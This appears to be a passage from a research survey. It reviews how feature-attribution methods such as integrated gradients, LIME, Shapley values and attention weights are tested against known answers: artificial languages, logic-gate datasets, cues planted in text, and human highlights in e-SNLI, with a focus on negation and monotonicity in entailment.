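Agreement tests assume that a model relies on the word the rule picks out. Researchers can replace this assumption with evidence by building a task in which only features they chose predict the label. If a model then labels new items almost perfectly, it must be using those features, because the rest of the input wouldn't help.

Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, call such a model a "grey box". We know which cues it depends on, but not how it computes with them.

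### Formal languages

Jumelet and Zuidema tested methods that score pairs of tokens instead of single tokens. They trained small LSTMs to separate well-formed strings from strings with an error, until the models got every training and test item right. They used three artificial languages:

- In the identity language, the first two symbols are the same and the rest are random, so "aabcb" is well-formed and "cabcb" is not.
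- In the bracket language, round and square brackets must be properly nested, as in "([])()".
- In the palindrome language, the second half of the string mirrors the first.

In each language, certain tokens depend on each other, such as an opening bracket and the bracket that closes it. A correct method should find that each of these tokens interacts most strongly with its partner. To score a method, Jumelet and Zuidema rank a token's interactions from weakest to strongest, rescale the ranks to run from 0 to 1, and average the partner's rank over all tokens and strings. Random interactions score about 0.5.

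Perfect accuracy on the bracket language doesn't prove that a model matches brackets. Jumelet and Zuidema made each ill-formed string by changing one bracket, which always leaves unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets of some type, so a model could get every item right by counting. But such a model would treat all closing round brackets alike, so a faithful attribution method couldn't reliably identify an opening bracket's partner in a string with several closing round brackets. Some methods had perfect scores, which suggests that the model did match brackets.

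Three of the methods they compared show the pattern. Group ablation removes two tokens together and measures the change in output. The Shapley interaction index, described earlier, averages the interaction of two tokens over all sets of other tokens. Integrated Hessians apply integrated gradients twice, to measure how one token affects another token's contribution. The results depend heavily on the attribution baseline:

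| Task | Baseline | Group ablation | Shapley interaction index | Integrated Hessians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | zero vector | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Identity | well-formed strings | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Identity | ill-formed strings | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Brackets | zero vector | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Brackets | other type of bracket | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Brackets | well-formed strings | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
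| Palindromes | zero vector | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Palindromes | well-formed strings | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| English | zero vector | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| English | padding token | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.52 |

On palindromes, the zero vector gave results no better than chance, while well-formed strings gave perfect results with two of the three methods. The zero vector is not a symbol of the language, so the model never learned how to process it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) excludes such inputs from its definition of faithfulness, which requires an attribution to predict what happens when we make the kinds of changes to the input that the model was trained on.

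The string "()" with the baseline "[]" shows why swapping the type of bracket works so well. The string is well-formed if we swap both brackets or neither, but not if we swap only one. Each bracket's own Shapley value is therefore 0, as with the entailment baseline that removes "not" and reverses the word pair, and only the interaction between the brackets shows what the model computes.

A tester must know the grammar in advance to choose such a swap. A more general baseline samples replacements that fit the brackets still in place. With this baseline, the Shapley interaction index reached 0.99.

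For the English test, Jumelet and Zuidema used a RoBERTa model trained to judge whether sentences are acceptable. They expected each word to interact most strongly with the word it depends on in a grammatical parse. The zero vector, which had done badly on brackets and palindromes, gave some of the best scores. Group ablation with replacements sampled together from a corpus scored 0.49, down from 0.94 on brackets.

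The difficulty of carrying results over from small tasks to large ones has been called the "Attribution Generalisation problem". But the known answer for English is also weaker, because RoBERTa may judge acceptability without using the parse. Agreement with the parse correlated only weakly with the model's acceptability prediction (0.14). We therefore can't tell how much of the change in results came from the methods and how much from a known answer that didn't fit the model.

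### Logic gates

*Saliency Methods are Encoders* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2024) uses tasks with no grammar. Each item in its ANDOR datasets is a row of numbers that count as true or false. Groups of inputs feed AND, OR and XOR gates (an XOR gate is true when exactly one of its inputs is true), and a further gate combines the results into the label. A few extra inputs have no effect on the label.

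The correct attribution depends on the gate and its result. When an AND gate is true, all its inputs were needed. When it is false, a single false input is enough to explain the result, so if both inputs are false, an attribution may mark either. For an OR gate, a single true input is enough to explain a true result, while a false result needs all the inputs. In a two-input XOR gate, both inputs are always needed because changing either one reverses the result.

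Entailment under negation is a two-input XOR gate, as the plants example showed, but the match doesn't extend to nested operators. "You can't live without strawberries" entails "You can't live without fruit", and this pair has all three reversing features: "can't", "without" and a more general word in the hypothesis. A three-input XOR gate in ANDOR would be false here, so results on the larger gates don't apply to such sentences.

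Schwenke and Atzmueller generated every possible combination of inputs and trained small convolutional networks and transformers on them. Their main results cover only models that got every held-out item right. They counted an attribution as a failure if a needed input scored below the highest-scoring irrelevant one. All twelve methods failed on some items.

A larger study, *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025), tested 14 methods on 21 datasets. The first column below gives the failure rate, with both labels weighted equally. The other columns give average ranks among the 14 methods on four criteria combined, so lower is better.

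| Method | Failure rate | AND only | OR only | XOR only | All three gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 26.4% | 4.5 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 7.1 |
| LRP-Rollout | 34.8% | 6.1 | 3.8 | 8.6 | 5.6 |
| Feature permutation | 35.1% | 7.8 | 8.9 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| KernelSHAP | 45.2% | 7.7 | 9.3 | 8.8 | 10.3 |
| Attention weights | 48.1% | 6.6 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| GradCAM++ | 50.4% | 8.9 | 9.9 | 10.1 | 9.8 |

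LRP-Rollout combines attention weights across layers, KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by sampling, and GradCAM++ comes from image recognition. Many methods lost information when several inputs were needed together, as when an AND gate outputs true. GradCAM and GradCAM++ had more trouble when one of several inputs was enough. Every method did badly in settings with XOR gates.

Feature permutation ranked best only on XOR and did poorly on AND and OR. It replaces an input's value with values that input takes in other items and measures the change in output. In an XOR gate with binary inputs, replacing either input flips the result about half the time, so both inputs should get credit. This may explain the method's rank on XOR.

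Any entailment dataset that mixes upward and downward positions contains XOR relations, although Schwenke and Atzmueller suggest that such relations are the exception in text and images. If they were, these failures would matter less in practice.

The results also count against a popular perturbation test that masks the low-scoring inputs and trains a new model on what remains. High accuracy is supposed to show that the unmasked inputs contain the relevant information. But the new models predicted more labels correctly than could be deduced from the unmasked inputs, by 22 points on average for integrated gradients and 54 for GradCAM++. Some of the excess came from statistical guessing, since an AND gate with several masked inputs is probably false. Even after allowing for guesses, gaps of 4 to 21 points remained. The pattern of masking can itself reveal the label, for instance if a method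 scores some irrelevant input low only when the label is true.

A model with perfect accuracy may still be influenced by the irrelevant inputs. They may move its output from 0.98 to 0.99 without changing the label, and a faithful method would then give them a small score. Schwenke and Atzmueller acknowledge this. Some of the attributions counted as failures may therefore accurately describe imperfect models.

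### Cues planted in real text

Bastings and colleagues, whose two accuracy checks confirmed that their models relied on the planted tokens, used three kinds of cue:

- A single token decides the label, "#0" for one label and "#1" for the other.
- "#0" or "#1" decides the label only if a certain third token is also present.
- Both "#0" and "#1" are present, and whichever comes first decides the label.

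The ordered pair resembles a noun swap in entailment, where "plants" followed by "flowers" gives a different label from "flowers" followed by "plants". In the second kind of cue, the third token activates another token, but none of the cues contains a token that reverses the effect of another, as "not" does.

If a review already supports the planted label, the model has two sources of evidence for the same answer. Bastings and colleagues therefore repeated the test with cues that contradicted the original label and got very similar results.

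The table gives the precision among the top-ranked tokens on film reviews of about 20 tokens. The gradient and integrated-gradients rows use attributions for the label's raw score, before the model converts it to a probability.

| Method and setting | BERT, single token | BERT, with context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, with context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
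| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
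| LIME, unknown-word token | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

For BERT, the gradient's L2 norm is the best method in the table and its mean is one of the worst, although both are computed from the same gradient. If a token's gradient has two components, 3 and −3, their mean is 0, while their L2 norm, the square root of the sum of their squares, is about 4.2. The mean can therefore be near zero even when the model is very sensitive to the token. However, the norm doesn't show whether the token counts for or against the label.

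The baseline matters as much for integrated gradients. On BERT's ordered pairs, precision was 0.71 with the mask token as the baseline and 0.14 with padding. For single tokens in a dataset of toxic comments, explaining the probability instead of the raw score lowered precision with the mask baseline from 0.69 to about 0.28.

On cues with context, LIME scored 0.88 on BERT when it replaced words with the unknown-word token and 0.62 when it used the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this is because the unknown-word token appeared during fine-tuning and the mask token did not. LIME's precision on BERT also rose with the number of altered copies, from 0.67 with 100 copies to 0.98 with 1,000 for single tokens in toxic comments.

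These choices still affect practical work. *DBR* (2025) presents a training method that makes models rely less on shortcuts. It identifies the shortcut words using integrated gradients with a zero baseline and the L2 norm of each word's scores. Bastings and colleagues didn't test this combination. If the method picks out the wrong words, the training will target those instead.

### Forcing a model to use the cue

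Even if a cue predicts the label perfectly, a model may not rely on it when other features predict the label too. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found this fault in an earlier test with pictures of dogs and birds. Each animal always had its own kind of background, so a model trained on the pictures could recognise the label from either the animal or the background alone. The test's designers had nevertheless concluded that a correct attribution should mark the background.

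Their solution is to weaken the original evidence by changing labels at random. If a binary label stays the same with probability $r$ and flips otherwise, a model that ignores the planted cue has an expected accuracy of at most

$$\max(r,\, 1-r).$$

With $r = 0.5$, the original features are useless, so a model with 97% accuracy on a large test set must be using the cue.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues planted a cue in beer reviews. They gave each review a random label, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. An LSTM with an attention layer got over 97% of the labels right. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, so an attention map would barely have highlighted the only cue the model could use.

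They also tested a dataset in which the articles in the first half of each review depended on the label and those in the second half were decoys unrelated to it. Across eleven training runs, the useful articles received 15.9% of the attention on average and the decoys 5.9%, but the standard deviation for the useful ones was 25.7 points. When the useful articles were in the second half, they received 12.0% on average and the decoys 12.6%. A single training run can therefore be very misleading about how well attention works as an explanation.

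Attention can be partly defended here, because the LSTM mixes information between neighbouring words before the attention layer is applied. The weight on "beer" may therefore reflect the "the" in front of it. The attention weights may be accurate for the vectors but still mislead a reader who takes each vector to represent only its own word.

Models that select a few words and classify the text from those words alone did much better. They found the articles almost perfectly when there were no decoys. With decoys, some also selected articles unrelated to the label. The design guarantees that unselected words don't affect the classifier's answer, but it doesn't guarantee that every selected word does affect it.

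The experiments with images had mixed results too. The models learned to recognise birds from planted artefacts such as watermarks and blurring. Shapley values did best, giving 69% of the total score to the altered regions, which covered 40% of the image on average. The correct share was close to 100%. Methods were often better at detecting a watermark than at showing that a model had relied on its absence. The same difficulty arises with MoNLI items that lack "not", because the label depends on the absence of negation, which no token represents.

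### Longer cues and removal tests

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, applied random labels to film reviews and planted ordinary words instead of artificial tokens. They added a word such as "terrible" or "excellent", added a whole sentence, or replaced certain words throughout the review. The replacements affected articles, prepositions, pronouns and punctuation, among others, and changed about 27% of the words. These are the precisions for RoBERTa:

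| Method | Added word | Added sentence | Replaced words |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Occlusion | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Shapley values | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Random | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

The last two columns probably understate how faithful the methods are. If every article, preposition and punctuation mark indicates the label, a model can predict the label from the punctuation alone. A faithful attribution would then mark only the punctuation and lose precision for omitting the rest. Redundancy also explains why occlusion does badly on replacements, since removing one cue leaves many others in place, as with the two copies of "not" in an entailment pair.

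Zhou and Shah used the same models of explanation to examine perturbation metrics. Since these metrics need only the model and the input, a computer can search for the ranking of words that maximises them. Their search gave a comprehensiveness of 0.74, compared with 0.68 for LIME and 0.33 for the gradient norm. But on the added sentences, the search had a precision of 0.67, slightly below the gradient norm's 0.70. A method can therefore come last on comprehensiveness and still find a planted cue better than the method that comes first. A method cannot optimise its attributions for a planted answer in the same way, because it has no access to that answer.

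### Tests on larger models

The models in these experiments are small and old by current standards, but *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to six open language models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. In its tests, the known answer is an example in the prompt instead of a word.

In one task, the prompt shows that "aa" becomes "aaaa" and "hh" becomes "hhhh". The rule could be to add two letters or to double the number of letters. Another example, in which "vvv" becomes "vvvvv", shows that the rule is to add two. The model then has to apply the rule to "i". Ye and colleagues placed the deciding example at random among the others, fine-tuned the models on each task, and kept only the questions that the models answered correctly. They added up the scores of the tokens in each example and checked whether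 the deciding example had the highest total, or one of the two highest.

Occlusion generally did best. Ye and colleagues point out that the task partly favors it, because removing the deciding example makes the question unanswerable. The gradient norm often beat integrated gradients and attention weights. Gradient-based methods generally did worse on larger models, and no method was reliable across tasks and models. Some methods often failed even when the model only had to recall a value listed in the prompt.

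The deciding example is informative only when compared with another example, because "vvv" and "vvvvv" alone don't show that the other examples suggest doubling as the alternative. This makes the task closer to entailment than a task with a single planted token is. But any of the other examples can serve as the comparison, whereas in entailment "not" has to combine with one particular pair of nouns.

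Two other studies of faithfulness use different interventions:

- Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, edited language models to produce pairs of written explanations, one faithful and one unfaithful. All the faithfulness metrics they tested often failed to beat a random baseline at telling them apart.
- *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares attributions for 116 internal features with the effects of changing those features. For Shapley values and integrated gradients, the correlation with the size of the effect was 0.26 to 0.28, but there was no significant correlation with its direction.

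Neither tests token scores, but the missing direction would be a serious problem for entailment, where an operator can reverse another word's effect.

Other recent work on large models has returned to perturbation tests. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses comprehensiveness, sufficiency and two related measures on six models. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) reports that its method won all 40 comparisons on two datasets with Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 8 billion parameters. Zhou and Shah's results are a reason for caution, since the method that scores best on such measures is not necessarily the best at finding a known cue.

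### Where the rankings conflict

The studies with known answers don't agree on the best method:

| Study | Model | Did well | Did badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastings and colleagues | BERT | gradient norm | gradient mean, integrated gradients with some baselines |
| Bastings and colleagues | LSTM | LIME, integrated gradients | gradient norm on two-token cues |
| Zhou and Shah | RoBERTa | LIME | integrated gradients |
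| Zhou, Booth and colleagues | LSTM with attention | word-selection models | attention weights |
| Schwenke and Atzmueller | small networks | integrated gradients, attention weights | GradCAM++ |
| Ye and colleagues | larger language models | occlusion, gradient norm | integrated gradients, attention weights |

The studies disagree less about attention than they appear to. Schwenke and Atzmueller's overall ranking combines four criteria, including how well the average scores predict the label across the whole dataset. On the criterion closest to those used in the other studies, whether needed inputs score above irrelevant ones, attention failed on almost half the items.

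The conflicting results on integrated gradients are harder to explain. Schwenke and Atzmueller took absolute values of the integrated gradients scores because this gave the lowest failure rate in their tests, while Bastings and colleagues kept the sign. Schwenke and Atzmueller also didn't test the plain gradient, so we can't tell from their study whether integrated gradients would have done better. The two studies used different networks, inputs and baselines, any of which can change a ranking.

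LIME and the gradient norm also swap ranks between BERT and RoBERTa, which have similar architectures. When Zhou and Shah planted a word only in positive reviews, the gradient's precision fell from 0.91 to 0.51, while LIME's stayed at 1.00. Bastings and colleagues always planted a cue for both labels, so the cue's design may explain part of the difference in results.

### From planted cues to "not"

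The main objection to these tests is that planted cues are much simpler than real operators, so a method that finds "#0" every time may still miss "not". The model learns the single effect of "#0" during fine-tuning, whereas "not" has a scope, combines with the words inside it, and occurs throughout the text language models are trained on.

The tests themselves provide some evidence for this objection. For LSTMs, gradient times input found single-token cues with perfect precision on all three of Bastings and colleagues' datasets. On long film reviews, its precision fell to 0.35 when the cue also needed a context token. If a second token makes that much difference, we shouldn't expect success on one planted word to carry over to an entailment that depends on several words.

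The usual reply is that failure on a simple case is still informative. When BERT relied entirely on the planted cue "#0" or "#1", gradient times input ranked the cue first in only 29% of short reviews. This gives little reason to trust the method's score for "not" in the same model, where the correct answer is harder to find.

This reply works only if the model and settings stay the same. Gradient times input failed on BERT but found all the single-token cues in the LSTM, and the zero baseline failed on brackets but did well on English. A failure is therefore a reason to reject that set-up, but much weaker evidence against the method in general.

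Zhou, Booth and colleagues recommend that developers first test an attribution method on a model that they have forced to use a known feature. For entailment, this test should include a cue that reverses another. A tester could plant "#0" or "#1" in each text and add a third token to half of the texts. Where the third token appears, the labels for "#0" and "#1" would be swapped. If the labels depend only on these tokens, an accurate model has to combine them as it would combine "not" with the direction of a noun swap. The tester could then compare methods and baselines on BERT before applying them to MoNLI.

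## How human judgements compare with the semantic answer

Researchers more commonly test attributions on NLI against human answers, usually the words that crowd workers highlighted in e-SNLI. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026), an audit of seven models that return probabilities instead of text, lists these highlighted words as the "ground truth" for NLI.

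### What the annotators marked

In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) showed each worker a premise, a hypothesis and the correct label. The worker highlighted the words that seemed essential for the label, then wrote an explanation using them. Each training pair has one annotation, and each validation or test pair has three.

The highlighting rules depended on the label. According to Camburu, workers labelling an entailment had to mark at least one word in the premise and could also mark words in the hypothesis. For a contradiction, they had to mark at least one word in each sentence. For a neutral pair, they could mark only words in the hypothesis. The highlights may also be incomplete. According to the review *Teach Me to Explain* (2021), an explanation of a neutral or contradictory pair counted as correct if it stated just one of the relevant elements.

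Camburu and colleagues also encouraged workers to focus on the non-obvious elements and not on parts of the premise that the hypothesis repeats identically. This rule matters more for monotonicity because both sentences in MoNLI contain the same "not", so a worker who followed the rule would leave it unmarked.

The plants example shows the effect. It isn't an e-SNLI item, but we can apply the rules to it in both directions:

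| Premise → hypothesis | Label | Decisive tokens | Highlights under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not holding plants" → "not holding flowers" | entailment | both copies of "not", "plants", "flowers" | "plants", "flowers" |
| "not holding flowers" → "not holding plants" | neutral | both copies of "not", "flowers", "plants" | "plants" |

Suppose an attribution for the first pair ranks the two nouns first and the two copies of "not" last among the twelve words. Its average precision is 1 against the highlights and 0.65 against the decisive tokens. An attribution that ranks both copies of "not" first and the nouns next scores 0.42 against the highlights and 1 against the decisive tokens. Scoring against the highlights therefore gives the higher score to the attribution that would suit a model that ignores negation, such as the BERT model that got 2.2% of the negated MoNLI items right.

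Workers could still omit an operator that appears in only one sentence, even though the rule about repetition doesn't apply to it. Camburu and colleagues point out that "A woman is a person" correctly explains two different labels. "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and contradicts "There is no person in the park". A worker who gave this explanation could highlight "woman" and "person" for both pairs, although the contradiction depends on "no".

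It is hard to tell how often this happened. In *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders*, Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot (2025) found that 73% of the highlighted words in the test set's entailment and contradiction pairs were nouns, verbs or adjectives and 8% were determiners, a class that includes "a" and "the" as well as "no" and "every". But SNLI contains few downward operators, so a low share of determiners doesn't prove that workers skipped the operators that mattered.

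Highlights also leave out the reason a word matters. In an example from *LiTEx* (2025), two workers both marked "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One explained that people don't usually wear them together, the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. *LiTEx* sorted the explanations for 1,002 e-SNLI pairs into eight types of reasoning, and 61.2% of the pairs had explanations of more than one type, even though the workers were justifying the same label for each pair.

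### Marking relations between phrases

A richer kind of annotation records which phrases go together. In *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* (Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2023), professional annotators linked phrases in the premise to phrases in the hypothesis and labelled each link as a synonym, an antonym, or a more general or more specific term. These relations come from natural logic, so the annotations seem closer to the semantic answer.

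The annotation rules, however, treat every position as upward. Under these rules, a more general phrase in the hypothesis supports entailment, and a more specific one makes the pair neutral. The paper's example is "All workers joined for a French dinner", which entails "All workers joined for a dinner". The rule works here because "dinner" is in an upward position. It fails for "workers", since "All workers joined for a dinner" entails "All French workers joined for a dinner".

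The plants pair would also break the rules, because it is an entailment whose hypothesis has the more specific noun. The annotation also could not record the shared "not". A program links words that match exactly, but it drops matches that consist only of stop words, and most lists of stop words include "not".

### How attribution methods score against highlights

Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Token-Level Explanations for Natural Language Inference*, trained an LSTM with attention on SNLI and compared explanations from several methods with the highlights. They measured the match by F1, which combines precision with recall (the share of highlighted words that a method finds). One of the methods, Anchors, looks for a set of words that keeps the prediction the same when other words change.

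| Method | F1 on premise | F1 on hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Tagger trained on the highlights | 55.7 | 65.4 |
| LIME | 53.7 | 61.6 |
| Anchors | 27.1 | 58.0 |
| Attention above a threshold | 19.6 | 39.9 |
| Attention trained to be more selective | 22.2 | 57.8 |
| Marking every word | about 31 | about 52 |

The last row follows from the precision that Thorne and colleagues report for selecting every word, which is 18.5% in the premise and 35.2% in the hypothesis. Plain attention did worse than this baseline on both sentences, and Anchors did worse on the premise.

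The tagger scored highest, but it was trained on the highlights, so it is not an attribution method. Thorne and colleagues found that it tended to mark words that people often highlight, such as "man", "woman" and "dog", instead of the words that explained the particular pair. A model can therefore score well by learning which words people usually highlight.

Zaman and Belinkov tested BERT models trained on SNLI and measured mean average precision. For the gradient-based methods, they tried both the mean and the L2 norm:

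| Method | Mean | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Gradient times input | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.63 |

Occlusion scored 0.55, Shapley values 0.52 and LIME 0.41. A random ranking would score about 0.30 on a pair of typical length, with 21 words, four of them highlighted.

LIME was the best attribution method in Thorne and colleagues' study but one of the worst in Zaman and Belinkov's. The studies used different models, and Thorne and colleagues ran LIME on each sentence separately. The treatment of signs may also matter. People highlight important words without indicating the direction of their effect, so any method that ranks words by signed scores is at a disadvantage. Switching to the L2 norm, which ignores signs, raised the score for gradient times input from 0.40 to 0.65. The score for the plain gradient hardly changes because it uses absolute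 values in both columns.

A preference for nouns would also help, because nouns make up 44% of the highlighted words in the test set. Kamp and colleagues found that the plain gradient almost always ranks a noun above its determiner.

Nguyen and colleagues used a simple word-matching heuristic that doesn't consult a model. It scores each word by how similar its meaning is to the words in the other sentence, ignoring stop words. They took the heuristic's choices as the reference and measured agreement on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At most of the cut-offs they report, human highlights agreed with the heuristic more than an LSTM's attention did, scoring 0.63 to 0.65 compared with 0.52 to 0.57.

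### Why agreement with people is weak evidence

Ju and colleagues call the use of human explanations as known answers a "logic trap", because a network need not reach its decisions the way people do. They accept that a match can be informative, since most attribution methods never see the human annotations and any similarity may come from the model. But they don't count a mismatch as evidence against a method, because an attribution that looks strange to people may accurately describe how the model works. They conclude that researchers can't use human annotations to compare methods quantitatively.

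The similarity may also come from the attribution method's own preferences, so even a match is weaker evidence than this argument allows.

Their experiment with deleted questions, described earlier, also shows why keeping only the items a model gets right isn't enough. The model gave the same answer without the question in 68.4% of the cases it had answered correctly, compared with 55.4% of those it had answered wrongly, so its correct answers were, if anything, less dependent on the words people would mark.

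SNLI has similar shortcuts. Camburu and colleagues cite a model that was given only the hypothesis and got 67% of the labels right. Words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" mostly appear in contradictions, while "animal" and "outdoors" are common in entailments. A faithful attribution for that model would assign no importance to the premise, yet annotators had to mark at least one word in the premise for every entailment and contradiction.

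However, some evidence suggests that the words people mark can matter to a model. Ray Choudhury and colleagues tested six fine-tuned models by removing the annotated phrase pairs or keeping only those pairs. The models depended more on these pairs than on random phrases, especially on pairs that several annotators had chosen. A limitation of such tests is that they give the model artificial inputs.

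That doesn't make agreement with people a measure of faithfulness. Basu and Chakraborty found near-zero correlations between the two on e-SNLI, using about 400 pairs per model. A sample of that size would detect a correlation of 0.14 about 80% of the time, so they could have missed a weaker relationship.

Zaman and Belinkov also compared the two properties, using translations to measure faithfulness. They assumed that a faithful method should treat a sentence and its translation alike, so they correlated the scores for English words with those for the corresponding words in four other languages. Gradient times input with the L2 norm had the highest correlation, 0.72, compared with 0.57 for the gradient and 0.04 for LIME.

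Consistency across translations can't be sufficient for faithfulness. The second-highest correlation, 0.70, came from a method that scores each word by the size of its internal vector and never uses the model's prediction.

Another experiment by Ju and colleagues suggests that consistency is not necessary either. They trained a model to select 40% of the words in an NLI pair and classify the pair from those words alone. They then replaced 10% of the words with near-synonyms, looking for replacements that changed the selection but not the label. The overlap between the old and new selections fell to an F1 of about 0.43 on one test set and 0.52 on another. The model gave the same label from a different selection of words, so a faithful attribution should have changed too.

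### Does the objection apply to semantic answers?

If a model ignores "not", a low attribution score for the word may be correct, even if a crowd worker or a semanticist marked the word as important.

We can check whether a semantic answer fits the model. If "not" is decisive, deleting it from both sentences should change the model's label, and the tester can run the model to find out. We can't check a human highlight this way, because the worker judged that a word was essential to an explanation but didn't say which replacement would change the label or whether the unmarked words were irrelevant.

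This advantage has a drawback, which Ju and colleagues describe as a second trap. A perturbation test is itself a kind of attribution method, so it favours methods that resemble it. Using film reviews, they compared a method that deletes words, one that substitutes likely alternatives and one that replaces words with padding. Each did best when the test altered words in the same way, and the padding method came last in the other two tests.

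Semantic answers could favour some methods in the same way, because decisive tokens are defined by replacing words. An occlusion method that makes the same replacements has an advantage over a gradient, which measures the effect of tiny changes. A gradient that gives "not" a low score may be accurate for tiny changes but not for removing the word. The tester should therefore say which of these two effects the attribution is supposed to explain.

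### Do people follow the semantic theory?

People's labels could follow the theory even if their highlights don't. Choi looked for signs of monotonicity in ChaosNLI, which has labels from 100 people for each of 3,113 pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI. If downward and non-monotone positions make inference harder, people should disagree more about sentences that contain them.

To find such sentences, Choi wrote a rule-based tagger. It parses a sentence, looks for words on a fixed list, such as "not", "without", "most" and "only", and uses the parse to estimate which part of the sentence each listed word governs. A sentence with no word from the list counts as upward. The tagger agreed with MED's class for the edited position on 88.3% of items. Choi had revised the rules twice using MED, so agreement is probably somewhat lower on other sentences.

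People disagreed more about hypotheses that the tagger classed as anything other than upward (Cliff's delta = −0.284). Cliff's delta is the probability that a random upward item has more disagreement than a random item from the other group, minus the probability that it has less. Ignoring ties, the upward item has less disagreement in about 64% of comparisons.

Part of this difference comes from mixing two datasets, because SNLI has fewer operators and less disagreement than MultiNLI. Within MultiNLI, the delta between upward and downward hypotheses was only −0.110. The tagger also made errors. In a hand check, about 11% of the sentences tagged as non-upward contained no operator that justified the tag. Errors at rates consistent with the check could account for most of the overall difference if they fell on the items that affect it most.

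Monotonicity also predicts disagreement on individual items only weakly. The tagger's classes explained between 3.3% and 3.6% of the variation, and a model with 20 features of the operators in both sentences explained about 5%.

People also gave similar reasons for upward and non-upward hypotheses. For 498 of the pairs, Choi had explanations sorted into the *LiTEx* categories, one of which covers logical conflicts. At least one person cited such a conflict for 23.3% of the non-upward hypotheses and 20.7% of the upward ones, a difference that chance could easily produce. If people were disagreeing about what an operator governs, we would expect a larger gap.

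ChaosNLI is also an unusual sample, because it contains only pairs on which exactly three of the five original annotators agreed. In *Selection Shapes the Boundary*, Choi repeated the comparison on almost 30,000 pairs from the SNLI and MultiNLI development sets, without selecting for disagreement. Choi had predicted that people would agree less on non-upward hypotheses, but in all seven comparisons they agreed slightly more. The deltas ranged from 0.030 to 0.059, below the 0.10 that Choi had set as the smallest effect of interest. Several comparisons reuse the same pairs, so the seven results aren't independent. The earlier difference probably resulted from how the ChaosNLI items were selected.

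Neither study can show that people follow the theory, because people can agree on a wrong answer, as they would if everyone ignored "not". Many of the sentences also don't test monotonicity. In one ChaosNLI item, the premise describes Lister's work with carbolic acid and Simpson's with chloroform, and the hypothesis states that they were "the only ones" to use these substances for that purpose. Most people chose "neutral", which they could do by noticing that the premise doesn't mention anyone else, without replacing any word with a more specific one.

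Pairs with a single edit are more direct evidence. When Yanaka and colleagues built MED, all three judges agreed with the theory's label on only 22% of the crowd-written pairs. People's agreement with MED's labels is therefore partly a result of how its makers selected the pairs. The other 78% isn't the rate at which people reject the theory, because bad rewrites may explain many of those failures.

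### Labelling everyday sentences automatically

A tagger like Choi's can find candidate pairs for testing attributions, but it can't supply the known answers by itself. The label table applies to pairs that differ in one phrase. People wrote SNLI's hypotheses freely and often changed several things at once, so a program would first have to find pairs with a single edit and determine the lexical relation between the two phrases. SNLI would yield few downward items, because only 5.5% of its development hypotheses contain a word that the tagger treats as downward or non-monotone. In MultiNLI the share is about a third.

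The program should then classify the edited position, not the whole sentence. Choi's sentence-level tags gave 42.8% of MED's upward items some other class, often because the sentence contained an operator that didn't govern the edit. At the edited position, the reliability of a tag depends on which tag it is:

| Tagger's class at the edit | Share correct on MED |
|---|---|
| Upward | 84% |
| Downward | 96% |
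| Non-monotone | 58% |

The non-monotone tags are unreliable partly because the tagger applies "only" too widely. It also doesn't let two downward operators cancel each other out, and it ignores conditionals, comparatives, prefixes such as "un-" and verbs such as "doubt". In the hand check of ChaosNLI, 12 of the 150 sentences tagged as upward contained a downward or non-monotone environment by ordinary linguistic standards.

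Human labels can filter out some of the tagger's errors. If the tagger gets the direction wrong, the theory will often predict a label that people reject, and the tester can discard the pair. But this filter misses errors that don't affect the label. In "People hiding in bushes to scare little children", the tagger marked "little" as a downward operator, although it only describes size. Given the pair "The man did not scare little children" and "The man did not scare little girls", the tagger would probably mark both "not" and "little" as downward operators, fail to cancel them, and correctly predict entailment. People would agree with the label, but the known answer would wrongly include "little" among the operators.

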